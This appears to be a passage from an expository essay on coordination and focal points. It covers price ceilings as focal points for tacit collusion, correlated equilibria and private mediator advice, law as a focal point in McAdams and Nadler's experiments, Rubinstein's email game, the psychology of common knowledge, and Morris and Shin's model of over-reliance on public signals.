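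Many models tended to choose whichever option came first in the list, so the 80% partly reflects a cue unrelated to the scenarios. In a version that stated the payoffs as numbers, the models matched 85% of the time, but the rate fell by 10.5 percentage points when Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options. The rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet dropped by only three to six points, so these models probably relied more on the content. Two copies of one model also have more in common than two strangers do, and pairs of different models scored 6 points lower on average across all the games. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

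### A ceiling that became a target

In the 1980s most American credit-card issuers faced a state ceiling on the interest they could charge. A ceiling is a formal rule against charging more, but it doesn't require anyone to charge the maximum. It doesn't constrain a bank that would otherwise charge less, but it does give that bank a number that all its rivals also know. Such a number can aid *tacit collusion*, in which rivals keep prices high or output low through mutual expectation, without an agreement. Banks that would all like to charge more still need to settle on a rate, and they cannot lawfully meet to discuss it.

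Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, tested whether banks used the ceilings in this way. Their data gave the most common rate that each bank charged between 1979 and 1989. Well over half the issuers charged exactly their state's ceiling. For about 80% of issuers the relevant ceiling was 18%, according to Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan (2020), in *Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?*

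A bank may match the ceiling without colluding. If it would otherwise have charged 21%, an 18% ceiling forces it down to 18%, and economists say that the ceiling *binds*. Knittel and Stango's statistical model allowed for this, and they still found that a statistically significant proportion of issuers matched a ceiling that did not bind them. The gap between card rates and the banks' cost of funds was also wider in states with relatively tight ceilings than in states with none. If the ceilings had only stopped banks from charging more, the gap should have been narrower.

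Collusion was more likely where a few issuers held much of the market, and less likely where the ceiling was high. Knittel and Stango also found that more new issuers entered where there were signs of collusion, and fewer where the ceiling was binding. This makes sense if collusion raised profits. By the end of the decade the market had become national, and collusion at the state ceilings was harder to sustain.

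Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan added records from about 200 banks a year for 1975 to 1982. In 54% of the reports, a bank charged every cardholder 18%. When interest rates fell unexpectedly by about four percentage points in 1980, banks did not reduce even their lowest card rates. These results suggest weak competition but don't show that the ceiling caused it. Some banks may also have explicitly agreed on rates. California's attorney general sued Wells Fargo and First Interstate Bank of California for fixing card rates. The banks settled for $55 million, so no court ruled on the claim.

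Recent studies of petrol stations make the focal-point explanation more convincing. In *The impact of price ceiling regulation*, Gatsios, Genakos and Papadokonstantaki (2026) examined isolated markets with few sellers, where they could identify which stations had been charging above a new price ceiling. Those stations cut their prices, as the law required, but stations already below the ceiling raised theirs. Among the stations that raised prices, those best placed to collude moved faster, came closer to the ceiling and ended up with more similar prices.

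In *Price Caps and Coordinated Effects*, Martin and Verboven (2026) studied about 3,000 Belgian stations and found that many prices were exactly at the ceiling or a whole-number discount below it. They estimate that abolishing the ceilings would lower prices by about as much as breaking up an explicit cartel.

Stations can also coordinate on numbers that no official has chosen. Lewis (2015), in *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations*, found that American petrol prices were higher and changed less often in places where more stations used prices ending in odd digits, particularly 5 and 9. This held after he controlled for other features of the local market.

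### Why experiments did not find the same thing

Laboratory experiments have produced different results. Hinloopen and Normann (2009), in *Price ceilings as focal points?*, found no evidence that a ceiling helps sellers collude. Engelmann and Müller (2011), in *Collusion through price ceilings?*, suspected that earlier experiments had made collusion too difficult, so they designed markets to give a ceiling the best possible chance of encouraging it. Collusion was still as unlikely with a ceiling as without one, and prices were close to the single-round Nash equilibrium. Engelmann and Müller suggested that economists might need to reinterpret the field studies.

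An experiment has an advantage here because it can run the same market with and without a ceiling. Credit-card researchers had to estimate what each bank would have charged without a ceiling, and states with ceilings may have differed from other states in ways their models missed. The petrol study by Gatsios and colleagues is less open to this objection because it followed the same stations before and after the ceiling was introduced.

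But a ceiling can only help sellers who are already capable of colluding. It gives them an obvious price to choose, but doesn't reduce the temptation to undercut that price once the others have chosen it. Banks and petrol stations watch the same rivals for years and can respond to a price cut, while participants in an experiment have an hour or two to learn to trust each other. If the participants would not have colluded on any price, suggesting one won't change the result. The field studies fit this explanation, since the effect was strongest where other conditions favoured collusion. The laboratory results therefore probably show that a prominent number is not enough by itself, rather than that it has no effect.

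### Rules for the sender, and signs of failure

An announcement is safest when it names a single option that has no close rival. If the water ministry asks for 100 litres a day while the local water company asks for 120, each household has to guess which figure its neighbours are following. Several rival thresholds are a sign that the announcement is failing, and repeating one of them more forcefully may not help. The ministry would do better to persuade the company to adopt the ministry's figure, or to adopt the company's.

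Before choosing, the sender can ask some members of the audience what they think the others will pick. Asking what they themselves would like is less useful, because it would have led the sender to choose blue and the number 7 for people who were about to settle on red and 1. If engineers and accountants confidently give different answers, a different option stands out to each group, and neither option will coordinate the two groups.

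The option should also leave the actors about equally well off, since a 1% difference in payoffs was enough to disrupt coordination on the Sears Tower. When that is impossible, the sender can look for a division that people already have some reason to accept, as the players did when they claimed the nearest discs. The sender can recognize the problem when every firm supports the idea of a common standard but proposes the one it already uses.

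A limit works better if others can see when someone breaks it. "No hosepipes" is easier to check than "100 litres" because neighbours can see a lawn sprinkler but not a water meter. The same test applies to technical measures such as perplexity (a score for how well a language model predicts text), which has been proposed as a common measure for AI developers. If the actors keep arguing about whether someone has complied, the limit is too vague or too hard to observe.

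Finally, the sender should find out what the actors were doing before it publishes a number. A limit meant for the worst performers also shows everyone else how far they could go. If households that used to manage on 80 litres start to increase their use towards 100, the ministry has given them a target, much as the states did with 18%.

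## Recommending actions that each actor wants to follow

A limit such as 100 litres a day is the same for every household. Sometimes, though, actors need to do different things, like the two firms whose market had room for only one expansion. Recommending that one firm expand works only if the other chooses not to. Robert Aumann, who doubted that promises would help the stag hunters, also developed a general test for whether people would choose to follow such recommendations.

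Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrated the test with a game of chicken. If each firm can yield (hold back) or dare (expand), his payoffs are as follows:

| | Firm 2: yield | Firm 2: dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Firm 1: dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one firm dares and the other yields. In the third, each firm independently yields with probability 2/3. Against such a rival, yielding gives an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 and daring gives 7 × 2/3, both about 4.67. The firms would do better if both yielded, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either could then get 7 by daring.

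### A die that only the mediator sees

Suppose a mediator rolls a die that neither firm can see. On a 1 or 2, she advises both firms to yield. On a 3 or 4, she advises Firm 1 to dare and Firm 2 to yield, and on a 5 or 6 she advises the reverse. Both firms know the procedure, but each hears only its own advice.

A firm that hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield". If the other follows its advice, daring gives the firm 7 and yielding gives it 6. A firm that hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard "dare" or "yield". Yielding then gives it an average of (6 + 2)/2, or 4, and daring gives it (7 + 0)/2, or 3.5. Each firm therefore does better by following its advice, as long as it expects the other to do the same. When both do, each gets 6, 7 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 5.

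The firms cannot do as well without her. If they toss a coin in public to decide which of them dares, each averages 4.5. If they choose independently at random, each averages 4.67, and both dare one time in nine.

The scheme depends on keeping the die hidden from the firms. If both could see it, each would know after a 1 or 2 that the other was about to yield. Each would then dare, hoping for 7, and both would get nothing. When the die is hidden, a firm told to yield knows that its rival may have been told to dare.

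The mediator could advise both firms to yield more often. If she does so half the time, and advises each firm to yield alone a quarter of the time, the average payoff rises to 5.25. But a firm told to yield then thinks the other has a two-thirds chance of yielding, so it expects 4.67 whether it obeys or not. Advising both to yield any more often would make disobedience profitable. Under the scheme with the highest average, firms therefore gain nothing by following the advice they hear most often, so a cautious mediator would advise both to yield less than half the time.

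### The obedience condition

A *correlated equilibrium* is a pattern of recommendations that each actor wants to follow if it expects the others to follow theirs. More exactly, it is a set of probabilities, one for each combination of actions, which all the actors know. Whatever an actor hears, it must do at least as well on average by obeying as by doing anything else. If the actor hears *a* and considers doing *b* instead, the condition is:

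Σ *p*(*a*, *s*) × [*u*(*a*, *s*) − *u*(*b*, *s*)] ≥ 0

Here *s* is a combination of actions for the other actors, *p*(*a*, *s*) is the probability that the mediator recommends *a* to this actor and *s* to the others, and *u* is this actor's payoff. The sum runs over every possible *s*. The condition must hold for every actor, every recommendation and every alternative.

In the die example, suppose a firm hears "yield". If the other firm also heard "yield", obeying lowers its payoff by 1 (6 rather than 7). If the other heard "dare", obeying raises its payoff by 2 (2 rather than 0). Each case has probability 1/3, so the weighted sum is 1/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 1/3. For a firm that hears "dare", the sum is 1/3 × (7 − 6), which is also 1/3. Both sums are positive, so a firm expects to do better by following either recommendation than by deviating from it.

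The condition also shows why recommendations cannot improve the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In Aumann's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The players could toss a coin to decide who defects, and would average 3 each, more than the 2 they get by both cooperating. But the player assigned to cooperate would get 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting. Defecting always gives a player more, so every term in the sum for "cooperate" is negative, whatever the probabilities.

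Aumann's main result was that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Their choices form one if they start with the same beliefs about everything uncertain, including one another's choices, and it is common knowledge that each player does the best it can with its own information. This holds even if that information is only what each happened to notice. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that the assumption of shared starting beliefs is hard to justify. A mediator who publishes her procedure in advance partly answers this objection, because she gives everyone a reason to agree about how likely each recommendation is.

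### What a public sender gives up

When an official makes a public recommendation, each actor knows what all the others have heard. Any combination of actions she recommends must therefore be a Nash equilibrium, or someone will depart from it. If she picks her announcement at random, such as by tossing a coin, the best she can achieve is an average of Nash equilibria. In Aumann's game, no such average gives both firms a payoff above 4.67.

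In many situations, having to recommend actions that each actor wants to follow does not limit what an authority can achieve. People who want to meet, or to hunt stag together, already have a Nash equilibrium that they all like best, and the authority only has to name it. Naming eight firms out of ten works for the same reason. The restriction matters when each actor would be tempted to deviate from the outcome the authority wants. A minister who wants both firms to hold back cannot achieve this with a public appeal, though a go-between who spoke to each firm separately could sometimes achieve it.

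Nobody can check the go-between's die, so a firm that keeps hearing "yield" may start to suspect that she favours its rival. She can't show it the other recommendations, because the scheme depends on keeping them private. A coin toss in front of witnesses is much easier to trust, though it achieves less.

### Whether people follow recommendations

Ignoring the mediator is also always an equilibrium, because if one firm ignores the advice, the other gains nothing by following it. So the theory can identify recommendations that people could sensibly follow, but it cannot predict that they will follow them.

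Each recommendation in the early experiments pointed to a Nash equilibrium, so a sender could have made it in public. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) used games without conflict, in which the equilibria were equally good or everybody agreed on the best one. Brandts and MacLeod (1995) used more complicated games, designed to test theories about how players choose between equilibria. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, cite both among the experiments in which a third party's suggestion influenced play. They add that in most such research the experimenter read the suggestion out, so participants may have complied to be helpful.

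In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2006) tried to get people to follow private recommendations that could give them higher average payoffs than any public signal. They used a version of chicken in which a player who dared while the other yielded got 48, and the one who yielded got 9. Each player got 39 if both yielded and 3 if both dared. The recommendations told both players to yield 25% of the time, and each of the two outcomes where only one player dared was recommended 37.5% of the time. If followed, they would give each player an average of about 31, compared with 28.5 from a public coin toss to decide who dares.

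Duffy and Feltovich (2010) report in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* that people followed roughly 80% of the recommendations. Cason and Sharma took this as a sign that players often reject advice, which Duffy and Feltovich thought too pessimistic. The payoffs support Duffy and Feltovich. A player told to yield had a 60% chance of facing a daring opponent, and so expected exactly 21 whether they obeyed or not. Since these players expected to gain nothing by obeying, 80% seems rather high. Players typically followed recommendations even more often when their opponent was a program that always obeyed, so some of the disobedience probably came from doubts about whether the other person would obey.

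But people might follow good advice merely because they like the sound of higher payoffs, or want to please the experimenter. Duffy and Feltovich designed their own experiment to separate these motives from the obedience condition. In their game a player who dared against a yielding opponent got 9 and the opponent got 3. Both got 7 if both yielded and nothing if both dared. Participants met changing opponents, and in half the rounds they received private recommendations drawn from probabilities that the experimenters had announced. Different groups received different kinds:

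- The "good" recommendations copied Aumann's scheme, with a one-third chance of each outcome except mutual daring.
- The "Nash" recommendations amounted to a coin toss between the two one-sided outcomes.
- The "bad" ones picked each one-sided outcome 40% of the time and told both players to dare the other 20%.
- The "very good" ones told both players to yield 80% of the time, and picked each one-sided outcome 10% of the time.

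The payoffs below assume that the other player obeys.

| Recommendations | Average for each player if both obey | After hearing "yield": obey / disobey | After hearing "dare": obey / disobey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 5 / 4.5 | 9 / 7 |
| Nash | 6 | 3 / 0 | 9 / 7 |
| Bad | 4.8 | 3 / 0 | 6 / 5.67 |
| Very good | 6.8 | 6.56 / 8 | 9 / 7 |

The first three kinds satisfy the obedience condition. The "very good" recommendations would make everyone better off than the others would, but they fail the condition because a player told to yield does better by daring.

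Participants were more likely to follow the good and Nash recommendations than the bad and very good ones. In nearly all cases they followed recommendations more often than expected by chance, but no group always followed them. Without recommendations, their choices were fairly close to the equilibrium in which each player chooses at random, which has a payoff of 5.4.

The weak response to the "very good" recommendations suggests that people weren't just trying to please, and that a promise of higher payoffs for all is not enough if each person can profit from the others' obedience. These recommendations resemble the minister's appeal for both firms to hold back. The weak response to the bad recommendations is more of a problem for the theory, because obeying them was in each player's interest if the other obeyed. Perhaps people saw that the scheme paid less than they could expect without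 it, and doubted that anyone else would take it seriously. A player told to "dare" also had little to gain by obeying, with an expected payoff of 6 rather than 5.67.

### Announcements about nothing

A signal can also coordinate people when it contains no information about the world. Economists call an irrelevant event a *sunspot* if it moves a market because traders expect it to. If everyone believes prices rise when a certain light comes on, everyone will try to buy when it does, and prices will rise. John Duffy and Eric Fisher tested this in laboratory markets in 2005 and found that announcements with no bearing on the value of the goods could still move prices, provided the traders understood the words the same way.

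In theory, a message can name an action or mean nothing beforehand and still support the same equilibrium, because players can learn to connect a meaningless message with an action. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) explain this in *Coordination via correlation*, where they studied whether people do learn the connection in a game like the choice between Luigi's and Fabio's. An official with one announcement to make can't rely on listeners learning it. If she says "Condition B applies", each listener has to guess what the others will take it to mean, so she would do better to name the action.

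### Law as a focal point

McAdams's proclamation "Drive on the right" easily coordinates drivers because none of them minds which side they use. Most laws, however, settle disputes in which one side wins and the other loses. McAdams argues that a mere pronouncement can still influence such disputes, using another of Schelling's examples. When the traffic light fails at a busy junction, a bystander steps into the road and directs the cars. She has no authority and can't punish anyone, but a driver she signals to stop can see her waving the cross-traffic on, so he has good reason to expect a collision if he keeps going.

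The argument applies only when both sides consider some outcome worse than giving way. Suppose two neighbours each want a strip of land along their boundary, but both dread a fight more than they want the land. They are in a game of chicken. If a rule awards the strip to one of them, both expect that neighbour to insist, so the other does best to back down. If one of them would rather fight than lose the land, a pronouncement gives that neighbour no reason to back down.

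A public statement can sometimes help even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the players meet repeatedly. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, give the example of people who overfish the bay they live around. They could limit the number of licences, the catch per person or the number of fishing days. Everyone may prefer any of these limits to an empty bay, and each may be willing to respect a limit while the others do, but they disagree about which one to adopt. A public statement in favour of one limit can settle that disagreement.

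### A spinner, a stranger and a quiz winner

McAdams and Nadler first tested the theory without mentioning law. Their participants were 103 undergraduates. The data record, *Focal Point Theory Test of Behavior and Attitudes* (Nadler and McAdams 2009), describes them as a convenience sample from the University of Illinois. They played about nine rounds of chicken, each with a new anonymous partner. If one player dared and the other yielded, the one who dared won $2 and the other got nothing. If both yielded, each won $1, and if both dared, each lost $1.

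One group played without a message. A second watched the experimenter spin a spinner that pointed to one of the two one-sided outcomes. In the third group, a student picked by lottery wrote the recommended outcome on the blackboard. In the fourth, the student who had scored highest in a quiz about a recent election wrote it. The experimenters secretly gave these students their messages, which repeated the spinner's sequence, so the three groups with messages differed only in who appeared to be making the recommendation. Under the instructions, players were free to ignore the message.

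| Source of the message | Players who chose the recommended action | Pairs in which both would do so, if they chose independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 26% |
| Spinner | 65% | 42% |
| Student chosen by lottery | 74% | 55% |
| Student chosen by quiz | 76% | 58% |

The percentage for the group without messages is how often players happened to choose what a message would have recommended. All three kinds of message made a statistically significant difference. The quiz winner had significantly more influence than the spinner, but the student chosen by lottery did not, and the two students' results were too close to distinguish. With only two sessions per condition, one unusually sceptical group could have shifted these comparisons, so the ranking of the speakers is less certain than the finding that messages had some effect.

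Before the spinner stops, each player can expect to earn $1 a round if both are willing to follow it, compared with 50 cents if both choose at random. Once it stops, the player told to yield can expect to earn nothing. Players told to yield were still more likely to comply than those told to dare. They had reason to, because a player who dares loses a dollar if the other does too.

Within an hour, players who were strangers to each other also began to treat the arbitrary message as a standard of fairness. On a seven-point scale, they rated partners who chose the recommended action 5.30 on average, and those who did not 4.54. They thought yielding was fair whatever the message, but daring was fair only when the spinner or the student had recommended it.

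### The cat and the contract

Because a spinner is very different from a statute, the 2008 experiments used law directly. In the first, 361 people with an average age of 40 imagined that a cat they had adopted as a kitten was stolen and that Morgan, who didn't know it was stolen, bought it at a market. Each side had to insist or give in without knowing the other's choice. Some participants read that no court had ever decided such a case, and others read that the law gave the cat to Morgan. In both versions, the police and courts would do nothing.

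McAdams and Nadler wrote two versions of the ending to separate the law's effect on expectations from any respect people have for law as such. In one, if both sides insisted, the cat would go to a distant shelter that might kill it, which made the dispute a game of chicken. In the other, it would go to a responsible owner far away, and insisting was the better choice whatever Morgan did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Respect for law could influence people in both versions, but a focal point could influence them only in the first.

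The second experiment asked 92 law students to imagine negotiating a contract in which only the compensation for breach was left to settle. Each side would write down one remedy, and they would have a contract only if the remedies matched. In one version, each side preferred the other's remedy to no contract, like the diners at Luigi's and Fabio's. In the other version, each side preferred no contract to the other's remedy. When the story mentioned the law, the legal default was the other side's remedy.

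| Dispute | Insisted, no law | Insisted, law favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, chicken | 44% | 27% |
| Cat, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |
| Contract, with a reason to match | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% |

The law reduced insistence by 17 percentage points in the version of the cat dispute where coordination mattered and by 2 points in the version where it didn't. In the contract dispute, the reductions were 30 and 12 points. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant for the contract but not for the cat (*p* = 0.12), which McAdams and Nadler attribute to the sample size.

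Subtracting the second effect from the first assumes that respect for law affects choices equally in both versions, which may not be true. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who defers to the law is certain to give up money. In chicken, someone who can't decide may need only a slight push, and respect for law could provide it without changing what they expect Morgan to do. Some of the effect attributed to the focal point may therefore come from respect for law. The choices were also hypothetical, unlike those in the spinner experiment.

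The participants' reasons suggest a limit to the effect. The law made virtually no difference among the 97 who said they had chosen based on what was deserved, even when insisting could get the cat killed. People convinced they are in the right may not be looking for a way to coordinate.

### Unequal players, coercion and the state

Wax (2000), in *Expressive Law and Oppressive Norms*, accepts the basic theory but doubts that expressive law can change conventions that keep one group below another. McAdams mostly analysed games with equal payoffs, in which a player who yields in one round may insist in the next. In many real conflicts, the roles are fixed and one side loses less by fighting. In one of Wax's examples, the weaker player gets 5 by giving way to an insistent opponent and loses 10 by fighting, while the stronger would get 2 by giving way and lose only 2 by fighting. The weaker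 player will therefore usually yield.

People will also coordinate without the law if they already expect members of one race or sex to give way. The difficulty is then the established convention, which everyone understands. A public statement in favour of the weaker side doesn't reduce what its members lose if they insist and their opponents don't back down, so those with the most to gain from a change also run the greatest risk in attempting it.

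Such conventions do change, and Wax and McAdams explain this differently. McAdams attributes the change mainly to "cranks", people who suffer little from conflict and so can risk insisting first. Wax thinks it comes from members of the disadvantaged group who are angry enough to insist even when doing so hurts them, and that a law can encourage them by endorsing their cause. McAdams and Nadler later moved partly towards her view, acknowledging that an existing norm can remain the focal point after the law has changed, and that a social movement may do more than the statute to change what people expect. Their experiments don't settle the disagreement, because the spinner experiment reassigned roles at random each round, so nobody was permanently on the losing side.

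Frederick Schauer objects that law works mainly through force. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, reviewed Schauer's book *The Force of Law* together with one by McAdams. Schauer admits that some people may obey without threat, but thinks they are too rare to show how law usually works. He defines coercion broadly enough to include shame, loss of reputation and exclusion from other people's cooperation. He would also say that coordination hardly needs the state, since drivers would develop customs and trade associations could decide which lettuce counts as organic.

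McAdams concedes much of this. He never claimed that expression matters more than sanctions, and he and Nadler write that other reasons for compliance are usually more important. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. If a driver keeps right for fear of a crash, or a trader keeps a promise for fear of losing customers, McAdams can call it coordination, and Schauer can call at least the trader's case coercion. But an official can't tell from the definition whether a pronouncement would work without a fine.

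Rasmusen adds that a penalty may be needed only at the start. If a fine establishes a practice and the government later repeals the fine, people may continue the practice because each expects the others to. He also warns that a government can lose this kind of obedience all at once, because people obey whomever everyone else obeys. In Shakespeare's *Henry VI*, two gamekeepers who had sworn loyalty to King Henry capture him after he loses the throne, explaining that they were his subjects only while he was king.

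The legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who studied how neighbours settle disputes by their own norms, makes a related complaint that theories like this one overrate the state. McAdams agrees that private people and institutions can create focal points too, and he and Nadler make "no special claim for law". He still thinks law has some advantages. It usually gets more publicity than other statements, people tend to regard it as legitimate, and officials may gain a reputation for correctly predicting what everyone will do. The spinner's only such advantage was that everybody in the room could see it, yet it raised compliance from 51% to 65%. A trade association or a leading firm might therefore do as well as a ministry in some disputes, though McAdams says little about which ones.

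## Deciding how precise and how widely known the announcement should be

In McAdams and Nadler's experiment, the players all watched the spinner stop and could see each other watching. With most announcements, people are less sure what others have seen. Every firm in an industry may receive a regulator's letter without knowing whether the others have opened it. The regulator also has to decide how much the letter should reveal, because a frank account of a bank's weakness can start the run that the regulator hoped to prevent.

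### Messages that arrive and still fail

People can all receive a message and still be unable to act on it together. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed how severe this problem can be. The version here simplifies Rubinstein's payoffs but keeps his argument.

Anna and Ben run neighbouring market stalls. A coach full of tourists comes on half of all mornings, and the coach company tells only Anna in advance. If the coach comes and both stalls are open, each stallholder gains 10. Anyone who opens alone, or on a morning without a coach, loses 10. A closed stall earns nothing.

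When the coach is coming, Anna's computer automatically emails Ben's. His computer sends a confirmation, hers confirms that it arrived, and this continues until an email goes missing, as 1% of them do. Each stallholder can see how many emails their own computer has sent and received.

1. If Anna hears that no coach is coming, she stays closed.
2. If Ben receives no email, there is about a 99% chance that no coach is coming, so he stays closed too.
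3. Suppose Anna's computer has sent one email and received no confirmation. Either her email went missing, or it arrived and Ben's confirmation went missing. Her email had to survive before his could fail, so the first explanation is slightly more likely, at 50.25%. If it is true, Ben has received nothing and is staying closed. Anna therefore has at best a 49.75% chance of gaining 10 and at least a 50.25% chance of losing 10, so she stays closed.
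4. Suppose Ben has received Anna's email, confirmed it and heard nothing more. His confirmation is slightly more likely to have gone missing than her reply to it. In that case Anna is in the position described in step 3 and is staying closed, so Ben stays closed as well.
5. The same reasoning applies after three emails, or thirty, or three hundred.

When the coach is coming, the first fifty emails all arrive about 60% of the time. Anna and Ben then both know about the coach, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of layers, but both stalls still stay shut in the only equilibrium. A better email service wouldn't help, because even if only one email in a million went missing, the odds in step 3 would still be slightly worse than even.

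The argument depends on the payoffs. Anna needs to be at least 50% confident that Ben will open, because she would lose as much by opening alone as she would gain by opening with him. If the gain were 15 instead of 10, she would need only 40%. Her 49.75% in step 3 would then be enough, and both could open as soon as Ben received the first email. The difficulty is therefore greatest for people who need high confidence in their partner, such as Artemis, who needed to be 87.5% sure of hers before she would hunt stag.

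Rubinstein found it hard to imagine a player still choosing the safe action after seeing 17 messages on the screen. Strzalecki, an economist who studies limited depth of reasoning, treats the game as a standard example of an argument that people don't follow to its logical end. Someone who stops after a few layers of reasoning may conclude that fifty confirmations are enough.

### One sender instead of a chain

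The coach company could avoid most of the trouble by emailing both stallholders itself. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) analyses a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If each email independently has a 1% chance of going missing, a stallholder who receives one can be 99% sure that the other has too, which is enough even for Artemis. The players still lack common knowledge, but they can coordinate as long as messages fail rarely enough given the payoffs.

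An official who addresses everyone at once has the same advantage, but it shrinks as the audience grows. Suppose a plan works only if every firm takes part, and each firm's notice has a 1% chance of not arriving. A firm that receives the notice can be about 91% sure that all the others did too if the group has ten firms, but only 37% sure if it has a hundred.

Officials lose some of this advantage when they brief people in separate groups. *Faulty Communication* extends the email game to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together, and finds that the lack of common knowledge can still prevent coordination. A ministry that holds five regional briefings may tell every firm the same thing, but a firm in the north knows only secondhand what firms in the south heard. A single meeting would be better, as would a published notice that everyone expects everyone else to read.

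### How people treat shared knowledge

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested whether people distinguish between knowing something together and merely knowing the same thing. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one scenario, participants imagined being a baker who could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns would pay only if a butcher made hot dogs, and the butcher would do so only if the price was high enough. Participants learned the price in different ways, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports how many then chose the buns:

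| How the baker learned the price | Chose to make buns |
|---|---|
| A messenger told the baker but not the butcher | About 10% |
| The messenger told both, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew | Just under half |
| The messenger also told the butcher that the baker would hear the price, and the baker knew this | Just under half |
| A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone | About 90% |

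An extra layer of knowledge made little difference, but announcing the information over the loudspeaker nearly doubled the share of people who took the risk. This suggests that people consider whether a fact is public rather than count layers of knowledge.

Later work supports that interpretation. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) gave people short stories about two characters who both knew of an event, such as a car crash. In the public version, the characters saw the event in each other's presence, and readers were on average 87.7% confident that they knew about it. Confidence fell to 76.2% for beliefs with two layers ("Ed believes that Sally believes...") but only slightly further, to 72.5%, for beliefs with six. When the researchers asked indirectly about a belief with 18 layers, which nobody could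 follow, 63.3% of readers accepted it as justified for the public event. Only 23.3% did so when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge.

Those 23.3% were wrong, and the same mistake can be harmful outside a story. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) examines it in three experiments with 802 people playing a coordination game. Participants often tried to coordinate on very shallow shared knowledge, despite heavy penalties for failure. If an official relies on private letters, some firms may therefore act as though everyone had agreed, and be harmed when others hold back.

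Publicity also matters when people pass on advice. *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, 2009) studied this with a game in which one player's low effort spoils the result for everyone. Each generation of players left advice for the strangers who replaced them. Successors did best when the experimenters made the advice common knowledge by giving it to everyone and reading it aloud. Private advice was much less effective. So was advice that everyone received on paper without hearing it read, because players could not observe the others receiving it.

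In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013) got a different result with pairs. Advice to choose the highest effort level raised efficient play even when the players knew only that both had received it. Under some conditions, one further layer of knowledge led to successful coordination more often than common knowledge did, which surprised the experimenters. The results may differ because of group size, since a player in a pair has only one other person to worry about. This result shows that common knowledge isn't always worth much extra trouble when the audience is small.

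Private information can also weaken the effect of a widely shared message. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) gave players random signals that had no bearing on their payoffs. Players readily coordinated on a prominent public signal, but its influence fell when they also received private signals. Private signals that closely resembled one another sometimes guided behaviour too, even where this contradicted theory. If most firms separately hear the same rumour, it may have some of the same coordinating effect as an announcement.

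### When everybody relies too much on one number

The features that help people coordinate on a public statement, such as wide publicity, also spread its errors when the sender is wrong. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin built the standard model of this danger in 2002.

Imagine many investors valuing shares in a mining company. Each wants a valuation close to the truth, because the ore will eventually come out of the ground, but also close to the other investors' average, because she may want to sell before then. Let *r*, between 0 and 1, measure how much she cares about matching the others, and let 1 − *r* measure how much she cares about the truth. Her best valuation is then

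(1 − *r*) × (her estimate of the truth) + *r* × (her estimate of the others' average).

A government survey publishes an estimate that everyone sees, and her own geologist gives her a private one. The *precision* of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise estimate has smaller errors. Let α be the precision of the public estimate and β the precision of each private one.

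1. If she cared only about the truth, she would weight the estimates by their precision and give the public one α/(α + β). With equal precision, each would get half.
2. Suppose all the investors give the public estimate weight *w* and their private estimates weight 1 − *w*. The errors in thousands of private estimates cancel out, so the average valuation is *w* × (public estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (truth).
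3. Substituting that average into her best valuation gives *rw* × (public estimate) + (1 − *rw*) × (her estimate of the truth).
4. Her private estimate enters only through her estimate of the truth, where it has weight β/(α + β). Its total weight is therefore (1 − *rw*) × β/(α + β).
5. In equilibrium this must equal 1 − *w*, the weight that everyone else gives to private estimates. Solving for *w* gives

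*w* = α / [α + β(1 − *r*)].

If α and β are both 1 and *r* is 0.75, *w* is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The public estimate is only as accurate about the ore as each private one, but it is a much better guide to what other investors will think. If the survey overvalues the company by £1 a share, the average valuation will be 80p too high, compared with 50p if investors cared only about the company's true value.

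### Can more precision do harm?

A more precise public estimate has smaller errors, but it also persuades investors to neglect their own information. Morris and Shin asked which effect is larger. They measured society's loss by the average squared distance between valuations and the truth, which is

*w*²/α + (1 − *w*)²/β.

Putting the equilibrium value of *w* into this expression and differentiating shows that the loss rises with α when

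β/α > 1 / [(2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)], with *r* above one half.

Private information must therefore be much better than public information, and investors must care more about matching each other than about matching the truth. In the numbers below, β is 1 and *r* is 0.75.

| Precision of the public estimate | Weight investors give it | Average squared error | Error if investors cared only about the truth |
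|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

A poor public estimate makes valuations a third worse than silence would. From there on, every improvement in the estimate helps.

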